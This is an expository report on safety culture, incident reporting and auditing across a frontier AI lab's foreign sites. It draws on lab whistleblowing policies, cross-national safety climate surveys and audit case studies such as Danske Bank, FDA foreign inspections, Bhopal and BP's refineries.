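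Headquarters could tell them apart by planting test incidents. It might put a clearly forbidden document in a batch of training data that it will later delete, or send evaluators an impossible score. A site that notices and reports 48% of incidents, as in the example, has about a 4% chance (0.52⁵) of reporting none of five planted incidents. So if all five go unreported, the site's low count probably reflects silence or inattention more than safety.

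Estimating the number of real incidents takes more tests. Suppose staff report 10 of 20 planted incidents and also send in 30 real ones. If they report both kinds at the same rate, the site had about 60 real incidents. But with only 20 tests, the true reporting rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which puts the number of real incidents between about 43 and 100. This range is still far more informative than the raw count of 30.

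Reporting rates estimated from planted incidents will often be too high, because planted incidents may be easier to spot than real ones and it takes little courage to report a mistake that no colleague made. Staff who have learned to expect tests may also dismiss a real incident as another test. If headquarters tests only its foreign sites, it will damage the trust that makes people there willing to report. It would do better to announce that it tests every site, including its own, and keep only the dates secret.

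System logs can be used to check staff reports without deception. Software can record when someone switches off a filter, changes a blocking score or reruns a failed test. If a site's logs show 40 incidents and staff reported 30, with only 10 on both lists, then staff reported a quarter of the logged incidents. If they also reported a quarter of the incidents the logs missed, the site had 30 ÷ 0.25 = 120 incidents in all, half of which appear on neither list.

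Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But staff have more reason to report something if they know the system logs it, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Logs also can't record an odd answer that made an experienced evaluator uneasy, so headquarters would learn about it only if the evaluator chose to mention it.

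A log check is particularly useful at a site where people hesitate over whether they can hide a problem, as Tan and colleagues' Singaporean participants did. Once staff know headquarters will see the change to the classifier anyway, reporting it is safer than hiding it.

### The channels labs have now

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about their internal channels. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff report to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024. The line accepts anonymous reports and runs 24 hours a day, which suits Singapore, but someone who understands the model may not be available when a report comes in.

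The current version of OpenAI's policy treats AI safety concerns separately from misconduct and has a section on how the company addresses them. Its table of contents also lists a country appendix, so the company evidently had staff abroad in mind. In its public introduction to the policy, OpenAI says staff may also report to government agencies, but its examples are all American.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three reporting channels: an emergency system for incidents that involve harmful use of its services, a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements, and a channel for anonymous reports of possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to the rules for the third channel, which added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could help a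 person in Zurich or London who isn't sure whether a problem counts.

According to AIWI's summary, Anthropic's noncompliance policy is written for employees and board members, and seems to let research partners and outside evaluators submit reports too. It would therefore cover employees abroad unless another rule excludes them. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer through an outside company's anonymous reporting tool. This officer also helps decide whether models are safe enough to release, so they may receive a complaint about their own decision. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president instead.

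Other companies disclose less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to answer the whistleblowing questions. A policy limited to employees may leave out people who matter at a foreign site. ByteDance's Singapore safety team, for instance, works with data vendors, whose staff may be the first to see a problem.

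Anonymity also protects people less at a small site. If four people in Singapore knew about the classifier, their manager can probably guess who reported it even if the software hides the reporter's name, so the company's ban on retaliation matters more than the anonymous form.

Outside assessors have rated those bans mostly by reading policies and asking the companies about them. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), AIWI called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies, after an expert group had reviewed the 2024 version and sent OpenAI its findings. Anthropic updated its policy later, so the gap may have narrowed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies say they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if those people aren't certain that a violation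 occurred. This protection is valuable to someone abroad who has seen only part of the evidence.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies. The median score for risk governance was 20%, although a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 75%. The risk governance score also covers matters such as board oversight and audit, so it doesn't measure protection against retaliation alone.

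A good written policy can't show how a manager in Singapore will treat the engineer at the next pay review. The published channels also barely cover ordinary near misses. Most are for concerns and suspected violations, and an engineer who wants to record a colleague's honest mistake may feel that a whistleblowing line is too serious for it.

Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish how often staff use internal reporting channels and what happens to their reports, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. For a lab with several foreign offices, a company-wide total could hide a site where nobody reports anything. Publishing figures for each site would reveal that site, but at an office with a dozen staff it might also reveal who had complained. The lab could give the site figures to a trusted outside reviewer and publish only the total.

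## Safety culture across sites and countries

Headquarters can't tell from a low count of incident reports whether a site is safe or its staff are not reporting incidents, but it can ask the staff. Companies in dangerous industries often survey their workers about safety culture and compare the answers across countries. Researchers have used the same surveys to debate how much a site's safety depends on its country.

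### Surveys, interviews and observation

A safety culture survey asks staff how far they agree with statements about their workplace. One of the best-documented examples comes from European air traffic control. *Safety sans Frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) used a questionnaire with 19 statements on six topics: managers' commitment to safety, colleagues' commitment to safety, collaboration, incident reporting, communication, and support such as having enough staff. One statement on reporting is "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged".

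Many safety culture surveys actually measure safety climate, which is how staff currently see the priority their organisation gives to safety. Reader and colleagues compare culture to personality and climate to mood. A survey taken in the week after a round of job cuts may mostly record staff's short-term reaction to the cuts.

Interviews can help explain survey answers. If half a site's staff disagree that the company is fair to people who report incidents, an interviewer can ask what happened to the last person who reported one. The air traffic researchers discussed their survey results in workshops and interviews at each provider, then used the discussions to draw up recommendations. Reader, who led the later stages of the programme, says that one large provider reported an 80% increase in incident reporting and better information about each incident. The better information makes it more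 likely that reporting rose because staff had become more open, rather than because there were more incidents.

Observation is harder because what matters is what people do "when no one is watching", as the National Academies' *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* puts it, and a visitor can't observe that directly. At an AI lab, an observer might learn more from old records, such as those showing how an evaluation team handled a strange result, than from sitting in on a meeting.

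Researchers disagree about how useful surveys are without the other methods. *Navigating The Safety Culture Construct* (Cooper, 2016) calls it "fatally flawed" to use attitude surveys alone as a stand-in for safety culture. Cooper found strong links between safety outcomes and both managers' behaviour and safety systems, but no published study linking values or norms to actual outcomes. By contrast, *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines* (Xu, Payne and Bergman, 2018) describes safety climate as one of the strongest predictors of safe behaviour and accidents. The two positions are closer than they sound, because climate surveys mostly ask staff what managers do, which staff can probably report more accurately than their own values.

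### When the same score means different things

A survey has measurement equivalence if people in two groups who see their workplace the same way also score it the same way. Without equivalence, a difference in scores may come from the questionnaire. Xu and colleagues distinguish three levels of equivalence, each requiring the one before.

Configural equivalence means the questions measure the same thing in both groups. German and Spanish each have a common word that covers both safety and security, so a team answering a translated survey might think about stolen passwords while the English-speaking team thinks about dangerous models.

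The other two levels concern how people turn an opinion into a number. Suppose staff answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average answer is

answer = *a* + *b* × real level

where the real level is how good reporting is at their site, also from 1 to 5. Metric equivalence means that *b* is the same for both groups, so an improvement raises both scores equally. Scalar equivalence means that *a* is the same as well.

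Suppose reporting is equally good in San Francisco and Singapore, at a real level of 4. Staff in San Francisco give it a score of 4. Staff in Singapore are more sparing with praise and score half a point lower whatever the real level, so they give it 3.5. Headquarters sees a half-point gap in the scores even though reporting is no worse in Singapore.

Now suppose Singapore has an *a* of 2 and a *b* of 0.5. Both sites score 4 and look comparable. If the real level of reporting then falls to 2 at both sites, San Francisco's score drops to 2 but Singapore's drops only to 3, and headquarters sends help only to San Francisco even though both sites need it.

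Several habits in how people answer surveys can produce such differences. Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle. Some tend to agree with whatever a statement says, or give the answer they think is respectable. People also judge their workplace against others they know, so an engineer who came from a careless startup may give a mediocre lab the top score.

Xu and colleagues tested for equivalence within one chemical company, using answers from 8,790 employees at 76 sites in 19 countries, surveyed in seven languages. They looked at national culture, language, rank, type of employment and working environment, and concluded that such divisions can prevent equivalence and invalidate comparisons between groups. The problem can therefore arise within one company, and even within one office, between managers and staff or between employees and contractors.

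The OECD has gathered hospital safety culture surveys from almost 650,000 health workers in 14 countries. A sample that large makes the averages very precise, but if one country's staff use the scale differently, comparisons with that country will still be wrong.

### Air traffic staff in 17 countries

Reader and colleagues asked whether one model of safety culture could fit many countries. They analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff, such as air traffic controllers, and 1,230 managers at 17 national air traffic providers. They wrote the questionnaire specifically for air traffic work, had it translated where necessary, and checked the translations by having them translated back into the original language.

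The six-topic model fitted both managers and operational staff in all four regions of Europe, and each question was tied to its topic about equally strongly everywhere. That is good evidence of configural and metric equivalence. But when the researchers also assumed that the groups had the same average answers, a standard measure of model fit fell by 0.152, exceeding their limit of 0.01. For managers alone, it fell by a borderline 0.015. Operational staff in different regions either had different safety cultures or used the scale differently, and this test couldn't distinguish between the two.

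The average scores for incident reporting, where higher means that people feel safer reporting, were:

| Region | Operational staff | Managers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 | 0.09 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 | 0.19 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 | 0.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 | 1.29 |

Southern Europe ranks last based on operational staff's answers but second based on managers' answers. A headquarters that relies on its site managers for this information could therefore get the ranking of its sites badly wrong.

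The researchers then compared the scores with national traits defined by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. One is power distance, the acceptance of inequality that came up in the research on withholding bad news. Another is uncertainty avoidance, or how uncomfortable people tend to be with unfamiliar or ambiguous situations. All the traits they tested correlated negatively with all six topics. The strongest correlation at country level, −0.40, was between uncertainty avoidance and incident reporting. Reader and colleagues suggest that people who dislike uncertainty may fear the consequences of admitting a mistake and rely too much on procedures that can't cover every case.

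Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, found the same negative association between safety culture and uncertainty avoidance among 13,616 air traffic employees in 21 countries. They warned that international comparisons will keep ranking organisations in uncertainty-avoiding countries below the rest, and may hide good practices there. They proposed adjusting each organisation's score for its country's uncertainty avoidance, which in effect compares it with the norm for similar countries.

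The adjustment helps find sites that do unusually well in difficult conditions, but a lab should not use it to decide whether a site is safe. If staff in one country really are more afraid to report a broken safeguard, the safeguard stays broken even if that fear is normal there. A lab should keep both the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

The survey's coverage may also bias its results, because none of the 19 statements is about whether staff follow procedures. If people who avoid uncertainty are more reluctant to skip a required test, their scores don't reflect it, though this habit would be very valuable to a lab with review gates.

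### Does national culture decide safety?

A correlation of −0.40 means that uncertainty avoidance accounts for about 16% of the variation in scores, leaving most of it unexplained. The evidence is also limited because everyone in a country has the same trait score, so the 2015 study's sample for national culture is closer to 17 countries than to 6,000 people.

More seriously, each country had only one provider. The Norwegian and Greek providers, for example, would differ in managers, pay, staffing, regulator and history as well as national culture, and the study can't show which of these matters. Reader and colleagues recommended studying a single organisation that works globally but is run from one country, a description that fits frontier labs fairly well.

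Janssens and Brett (1995), in *Confirmatory Cross-Cultural Research*, studied plants in the United States, France and Argentina that belonged to one division of an American multinational and worked under the same corporate safety policy. They examined whether workers who thought management cared about employees also thought that safety was a priority. This link was weaker in France than in the United States and stronger in Argentina. An emphasis on production also had less effect on workers' sense of safety in Argentina than in the United States.

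The study suggests that the same message from headquarters can have different effects in different countries, though it measured perceptions and doesn't show that anyone in France behaved less safely. If French workers don't take general kindness as a sign that safety comes first, a manager in Paris has to show that priority more directly, for instance by delaying a launch. The researchers had predicted the differences from the countries' cultures, which strengthens their case, but with only three countries, something else about the plants could explain them.

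*The role of national culture in determining safety performance* (Mearns and Yule, 2009) compared the two explanations in the oil and gas industry. It concluded that more immediate influences, such as whether workers believed management was committed to safety, affected behaviour more than national values did. This is plausible, since workers deal with their managers every day, but national culture may also affect how managers behave and what workers take as a sign of commitment.

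Countries with similar cultures can also have very different safety records. Reader and colleagues cite a joint construction project in which Danish workers had lost-time injuries at four times the rate of Swedish workers. The explanations included safety legislation, job stability, training and attitudes. Both countries are in the region that scored best in the air traffic surveys, so a national-culture score would have been little help in predicting the difference.

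Safety climate can also differ between employers in the same country. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* compared multinational and local companies in Pakistan. The multinationals' safety climate met the survey's threshold, and their results were consistent across topics. Staff at the local companies rated management higher than they rated workers, which the researchers attributed to fear of retaliation, even though the survey was anonymous. If they are right, a high score for management can be a sign that staff are afraid to criticize it.

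On this evidence, national culture has a real but modest influence, and it is a poor explanation for a particular site's problems until someone has checked the alternatives. A lab's Singapore office might score lower than its London office on speaking up for reasons other than culture. It might have opened only a year ago, with staff who have never seen a colleague report a mistake and keep their job. Its pay might depend more on launch dates, its manager might be worse, or local law might protect whistleblowers less. With two sites and half a dozen possible causes, no statistical method can identify which one is responsible.

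Comparisons inside a site are more useful. If two teams in Singapore have very different scores, the country can't be the reason. If the office's scores jump after a new manager arrives, the manager is the likely cause. If staff who grew up in ten different countries give similar answers, those answers probably reflect the office they share. The air traffic providers couldn't easily run this last check, because most of their staff were nationals of the host country.

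### Judging people by their passports

Judging individuals by national averages is dangerous. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation reports that national culture is now considered when hiring pilots from other countries, though it adds that national characteristics won't fit everyone. OSHwiki, a workplace safety encyclopedia, calls predicting a person's attitudes from their nationality the "passport approach" and says it leads to false conclusions.

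In the air traffic figures, operational staff in Western Europe scored higher on incident reporting than those in Eastern Europe, but answers varied widely within each region. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the Eastern group has about a 43% chance of scoring higher than one from the Western group, close to the 50% expected if the regions did not differ.

The difference between Northern and Southern Europe is much larger. By the same calculation, a Southern respondent has only about a 6% chance of scoring higher than a Northern one. But respondents were rating their employer, not themselves. A controller who gives a provider 2 out of 5 for how it treats reporters may be willing to speak up, and the low rating is itself an example of doing so. It would make no sense for a lab to turn that person down because their country has a weak reporting culture.

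National averages for safety culture may not apply to technical staff. *Safety culture and power* (Tear and Reader, 2018) surveyed 13,573 people at 21 air traffic providers and found that managers saw safety culture more positively than front-line staff, especially in countries with high power distance. But *Divergent perceptions of safety culture between occupational groups* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2016) found that national norms on power distance didn't affect the views of engineers and technical staff. Most people who work on models are closer to engineers than to air traffic controllers, so the national pattern may be weaker at an AI lab, though nobody has published a test of this.

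### Comparing a lab's own sites

Outsiders have so far judged labs' safety cultures mainly from documents. When Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks, xAI received 50% for risk culture, largely because its framework mentions surveying employees for their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability. Such a survey might be useful, but it wouldn't show whether engineers are afraid of their managers. xAI also received 75% for its speak-up culture, based on written promises to protect whistleblowers.

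*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that independent auditors examine how a whole company works, with access to its models and governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would periodically assess slower-changing things, including safety culture, in depth, while software monitored faster changes. But culture can change quickly when jobs are at risk, as it did at the British dairy firm, so closing a team or moving its projects should also prompt an assessment.

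An auditor comparing safety culture in London and San Francisco would need survey questions about the work people do there. For people who train models, a statement such as "My manager would support me if I delayed a launch over an odd result" would be more relevant than "I wear the right protective equipment." There is some precedent for tailoring surveys this way. Keiser and Payne (2018) tested separate safety climate surveys for five kinds of university laboratory, including one for computer and human-subjects research.

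The auditor could check whether sites use the scale the same way by asking everyone to rate the same short fictional case, such as an evaluator who reruns a failed test and reports only the pass. If staff in Singapore rate the case half a point more harshly than staff in San Francisco, their lower marks for their own office may reflect stricter scoring rather than a weaker safety culture.

Differences in average survey scores are less reliable when offices are small. If answers vary about as much as they did in air traffic control, chance could easily produce a gap of a third of a point between two sites with 60 staff each. If one of the sites had only a dozen people, the gap could be more than half a point. At a site that small, an auditor will learn more from talking to staff, preferably without their manager present.

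The comparison should also include measures of conduct, such as how long staff take to report a fault the system has logged, and how the site treated the last person who asked to postpone a run. The auditor should record each site's age, staff turnover, pay incentives and reporting lines. Otherwise, a difference between a new office and an old one will look like a difference between countries.

Staff at the San Francisco headquarters need to take the same safety culture survey as staff at other sites, because the culture at headquarters may be weaker than the culture abroad. People at headquarters tend to treat their own habits as the standard and any difference abroad as a fault. They also work in the same building as the executives who want to launch, and may have more to gain from pleasing them. A London office full of safety researchers could easily be a better place to raise a doubt.

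Headquarters can cause a foreign site's low safety culture score. One statement in the air traffic survey is "We get timely feedback on the safety issues we raise". If evaluators in London disagree with it, the people who failed to reply may well be at headquarters in San Francisco.

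## Audits of foreign units: what they find and why findings lapse

Headquarters can use a survey to learn what a site's staff think about safety. In an audit, people from outside the site check what the staff do. They read records, watch the work and ask questions, then list whatever falls short of the rules.

Suppose auditors from San Francisco visit the imaginary Singapore office to check that it tests every model it fine-tunes. They may miss that the team skipped the test on four models. They may report the skipped tests, but nobody acts on the report. Or the team may test every model for two months and then start skipping tests again. The lab has untested models in all three cases, but the right fix depends on what went wrong. Better auditors won't help if managers ignore audit findings, and a strict deadline for correcting problems won't help if the team meets it and later goes back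 to skipping tests.

### A branch with its own computers

Managers in Copenhagen at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, failed for years to see what was happening in their Estonian branch. Danske bought a small Estonian bank in 2007 and made it a branch the next year. The branch had thousands of customers from outside Estonia, many with links to Russia. In September 2018 the law firm Bruun & Hjejle published an investigation commissioned by Danske. About €200 billion had passed through these customers' accounts between 2007 and 2015, and the investigators considered a large part of it suspicious.

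Danske had meant to move the branch onto the group's computer systems, but dropped the plan in 2008 because of the cost. The branch kept its own systems, and its staff wrote many documents in Estonian or Russian. Head office in Copenhagen couldn't monitor the branch's customers and payments as it did elsewhere, so it relied on what the branch reported about its own controls. It did have some outside warning in 2007, when Russia's central bank told the Danish regulator that customers of the Estonian bank were making payments of doubtful origin.

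On 27 December 2013 Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's trading business in the Baltic countries, sent head office in Copenhagen a written warning about a British-registered customer that had filed false accounts while moving large sums through the Estonian branch. The warning was specific enough to check, and internal auditors who went to Estonia early in 2014 confirmed much of what he had described.

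Danske didn't finish closing these customers' accounts until about two years later. Separate computers and unfamiliar languages help explain why Copenhagen knew so little before Wilkinson's warning, but not the delay after it.

### Surprise visits and the plant's own interpreter

Auditors who can read every record may still see a site that has prepared for them. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has struggled with this problem for years. Its inspectors almost always arrived unannounced at American plants, but foreign plants generally had notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress.)

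A plant can use the time before an inspection to fix real problems, which helps patients somewhat, or to falsify records. At one plant in China, an inspector who questioned the staff learned that they had falsified several documents for the inspection, including cleaning reports and production records.

The plant usually supplied the interpreter too. The FDA couldn't judge the interpreter's competence or confirm that the translation was accurate and complete. A worker who wanted to tell the inspector about a problem had to go through someone the employer had chosen.

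The FDA had practical reasons for giving foreign plants notice. Inspectors based in the United States might need several months to get visas and arrange travel, and a plant that expects a visit can have the right people and records ready. But no American law required notice, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out.

Between January 2014 and August 2015, the FDA tried giving plants in India one business day's notice or less of inspections. It stopped partly because it had begun without a proper protocol or criteria for judging the results. It kept one useful change, no longer involving plants in inspectors' visas and hotel bookings.

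In March 2022, the FDA began a better-designed trial. It planned about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with no more than 72 hours' notice, which it counts as unannounced. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the agency had started 114 inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. In the early Indian visits, inspectors found one plant out of business and another whose staff said they weren't ready. Both times, the inspectors went to a different plant the next day. A trial of independent interpreters in China, which the FDA had first hoped to begin in May 2020, still hadn't started.

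On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand surprise visits to foreign plants making food, medicines and other medical products. It called the old practice a "double standard" and said it would clarify its policies so that inspectors refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. Months earlier, officials had told GAO that the final evaluation of its trial of surprise visits would take several years, so the FDA decided to expand them before it knew how much more inspectors would find that way.

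The case for surprise visits is still strong, because the argument for treating plants equally doesn't depend on the trial's result. Staffing is the harder problem. Surprise visits are easiest for inspectors who already live in the country, but in June 2024 the FDA had vacancies in four of its seven inspector posts in India and seven of its nine in China. For safety, the FDA also sent two inspectors on each surprise visit in the trial, where one had usually gone alone.

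### Twice as many serious problems, or the same number?

In its announcement the FDA said that it found serious deficiencies abroad "more than twice as often" as at home, even though foreign plants had notice. GAO's figures for drug plants in the fiscal years 2018 to 2020 seem to contradict this:

| | Foreign plants | American plants |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 2,286 | 1,812 |
| Inspections with any deficiency | 1,502 (66%) | 1,167 (64%) |
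| Inspections with deficiencies serious enough for regulatory action | 244 (11%) | 203 (11%) |

GAO expresses the last row as a share of inspections with deficiencies, which gives 16% abroad and 17% at home. The foreign and domestic figures hardly differ on either measure.

Both statements can be true because GAO counted only drug plants, while the FDA's announcement also covers food and other medical products. The announcement describes about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year. Drug plants make up a much larger share of the foreign total than of the domestic total. In fiscal 2023 the FDA inspected 621 foreign drug plants, about 21% of 3,000, and 444 American ones, about 4% of 12,000.

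That difference could account for the whole gap. Suppose inspectors find serious deficiencies in 11% of drug inspections and 1% of all others, with no difference between home and abroad. (The 1% is invented.) The overall rates would then be:

foreign: 0.207 × 11% + 0.793 × 1% ≈ 3.1%

domestic: 0.037 × 11% + 0.963 × 1% ≈ 1.4%

The foreign rate is more than twice the domestic one, although no foreign plant in the example is worse than an American plant of the same kind.

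The dates may also matter, because the FDA didn't say which years its claim covered and the mix of inspections changed during the pandemic. The share of drug inspections with serious findings rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, probably because inspectors concentrated on plants they already had reason to suspect. By 2023 the share had returned to about its earlier level.

The number of serious cases also depends on whether one counts FDA staff's first recommendations or the agency's final classifications. GAO used the final classifications. Between 2018 and 2020, the FDA downgraded roughly 40% of the foreign inspections that staff had first recommended for regulatory action. It can downgrade a case because the evidence is too weak, but also because the plant has fixed the problem or promised to. Counting first recommendations would give a higher number, but it would widen the gap between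 foreign and American plants only if the FDA downgraded foreign cases more often than American ones.

Without data on the years and product types, nobody outside the FDA can tell how much of the gap each of these explains. Product mix probably matters most, because it can produce the gap on its own.

GAO's similar figures don't prove that foreign plants are as good as American ones, though, because most foreign plants had weeks to prepare for inspection while most American plants had no time. If inspectors still found serious problems equally often, the foreign plants may have been worse when they weren't expecting an inspection. The comparison of Puerto Rican and mainland plants mostly avoided this difference in preparation time, because the FDA treats both as domestic. Results in China and India were also worse than the overall foreign figure.

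A lab comparing its sites could make the same mistakes. If it audits the training team in Singapore and the sales team in San Francisco, Singapore will have more serious findings because its work is more dangerous. If Singapore also gets a month's notice of the audit, that will lower its count, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor can also see a problem and leave it out of the report. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor to measure what they released. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could expect to lose the client.

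In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test a new audit system at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Other technicians remeasured pollution at some of the plants, without warning, to check the auditors' figures. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

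Under the old system, the audits were nearly worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust that plants release into the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard it had broken. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and didn't require more honest auditors.

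Pollution from the plants then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across all the pollutants measured. This was a modest improvement, and most of it came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations.

The experiment simultaneously changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was checked, so it can't show which change had the largest effect. A lab that copied only the random assignment might see less benefit, because auditors who don't fear losing a client may still do lazy work if nobody repeats their measurements.

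### What the auditors told Bhopal

At Bhopal in central India, auditors from the parent company reported serious problems at a foreign plant, then left the plant to deal with them. On the night of 2 December 1984, the plant released over 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). Judge Mansfield of an American appeals court later put the toll at over 2,000 deaths and over 200,000 injuries, though some estimates of the deaths are far higher.

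The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of this subsidiary, according to CounterPunch's *The Crime of Union Carbide* (2010).

In May 1982 three of the parent's American employees surveyed safety at the plant, which had recently had several accidents. In December 1981 a leak of phosgene, another poisonous gas, killed a maintenance worker, and in February 1982 a pump seal failed and at least 25 people went to hospital. The survey team reported "major" concerns and the possibility of "serious personnel exposure". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *In re* Union Carbide (1986), described the survey as apparently fairly extensive.

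According to the court, Warren Woomer, a former manager of the Bhopal plant, stated that the Indian company had asked for the survey and that the survey wasn't meant to police the plant. He said the plant's managers were solely responsible for acting on it. The victims' lawyers didn't contest this description.

Union Carbide has since maintained that the plant dealt with the survey's concerns well before the disaster and that those concerns had nothing to do with the leak, but its critics dispute this. Multinational Monitor counted four serious accidents between December 1981 and October 1982, so at least some trouble continued after the survey. Two more workers went to hospital in 1983 after exposure to gas. The victims' lawyers could point to three audits by the parent's employees, in 1979, 1980 and 1982, but none in the two and a half years before the leak. The parent therefore seems to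 have relied mainly on the plant's assurances that the repairs were complete.

Even perfect repairs in 1982 might not have been enough, because the plant changed afterwards. The campaign page *UCC's Report* quotes Union Carbide's own investigators, who found that the refrigeration system for the stored MIC had been out of operation since June 1984. Colder MIC would have reacted more slowly and given staff considerably more time to respond. Because the shutdown came two years after the audit, the parent company needed either another visit or a rule that the plant report whenever it turned off a safety system.

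Union Carbide, the parent, also had a more recent warning from its MIC plant at Institute, West Virginia. Engineers used that plant's blueprints to build the one in Bhopal, according to *Rethinking Bhopal*. A safety team surveyed the Institute plant in July 1984, and management received the report on 11 September. The team warned that water could leak into a storage tank and start a runaway reaction. Less than three months later, water started a runaway reaction in a tank at Bhopal, though how the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide has argued that an employee put it in deliberately.

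The two plants differed in some ways, so someone would have had to work out how far the warning applied, but sending it would have taken very little effort. When auditors at one site find a fault in a shared design, a lab should assume that every site with that design has the fault until someone has checked.

The parent's responsibility for Bhopal was the central dispute in the American lawsuit. Union Carbide said Indian staff alone had managed and run the plant, with almost no contact with the United States. The victims' lawyers replied that the parent had supplied the basic design under a 1973 agreement, and that an engineer it assigned had approved the detailed plans. The District Court decided that Indian courts were better placed to determine the cause, and made no finding on liability. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989, before any full civil trial.

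This sort of dispute can affect audits long before a disaster. A parent that wants courts to treat its subsidiary as a separate company has a reason to call its audits advice and leave repairs to local managers. A lab that owns its foreign offices through separate companies could face the same temptation. For safety, it should resist, because the people in San Francisco who best understand a fault may also be the only ones who can insist on fixing it.

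### Findings that kept coming back at BP

BP had the opposite arrangement from Union Carbide, with its head office in London and five refineries in the United States. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blamed the accident on organisational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the company.

At the board's urging, BP paid for an independent review of all five refineries, led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. Its findings give an unusually detailed account of how a large company can audit itself regularly and keep finding the same problems. The panel didn't investigate what caused the explosion, so its findings can't show that better audits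 would have prevented it.

BP audited each refinery's process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks, about every three years. An audit typically lasted one working week. The auditors were nearly always BP employees from another site. They needed ten years' experience, though not in auditing, and BP gave them no formal audit training. They sometimes recorded breaches of the law or of company policy as suggestions. They spent much of the week talking to workers, but BP's own investigators concluded that the Texas City audits had concentrated on documented systems and not on whether people followed them.

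Even so, the auditors found a great deal, which makes BP's case so instructive. They repeatedly reported that refineries were late in inspecting the equipment that prevents explosions, such as the valves that release dangerous pressure:

| Refinery | Overdue in an earlier audit | Overdue in the next audit |
|---|---|---|
| Carson | 650 relief valves and 62 pressure vessels (2002) | 134 relief valves and 166 pressure vessels (2005) |
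| Toledo | 44 pressure safety valves (2001) | 54 pressure safety valves (2004) |
| Whiting | More than 10% of relief valves (2001) | 100 relief valves and 534 critical alarm components (2003) |
| Texas City | A "large number" of inspections of relief and vent systems (2001) | Relief valves and other equipment, number not given (2004) |

Carson evidently worked hard on its relief valves, but meanwhile the number of its pressure vessels overdue for inspection more than doubled. According to the Baker Panel, BP responded to audits by identifying the overdue inspections and making a concerted effort to complete them. But it didn't fix whatever had made them late, so the list grew again and the next auditors found another backlog.

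Some responses were less honest, or at least less complete. The Cherry Point refinery in Washington state closed a 2002 finding about testing its fire water systems. Three years later the auditors found it still hadn't tested them, and wrote that the refinery had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". It had closed two other findings because its inspection department promised to do the work.

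The panel also judged Cherry Point to have the most open and trusting atmosphere of the five refineries, so false closures don't require a frightened or cynical workforce. Someone who sincerely intends to run a test next month can mark it as finished today, and a lab should expect this at its most trusting sites too.

At BP, nobody outside a refinery checked whether a problem had been fixed until the next audit, so it could be wrongly recorded as fixed for three years. The refinery manager received the audit report and had wide discretion over how to respond. Senior executives saw little of it, and the vice-president for safety and technology in refining didn't receive the reports on the American refineries.

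BP combined other safety figures at each level of management, so the figures that reached the head of the refining and marketing business no longer showed individual refineries. Executives could therefore see a reasonable average while one refinery was in trouble.

They did know in general that repairs were slow. BP's internal auditors reported poor follow-up for three years running, and in August 2005, five months after the explosion, wrote that there seemed to be "little consequence for failure to close actions". BP's chief executive, John Browne, later told the panel that "there was a stubbornness around getting things done."

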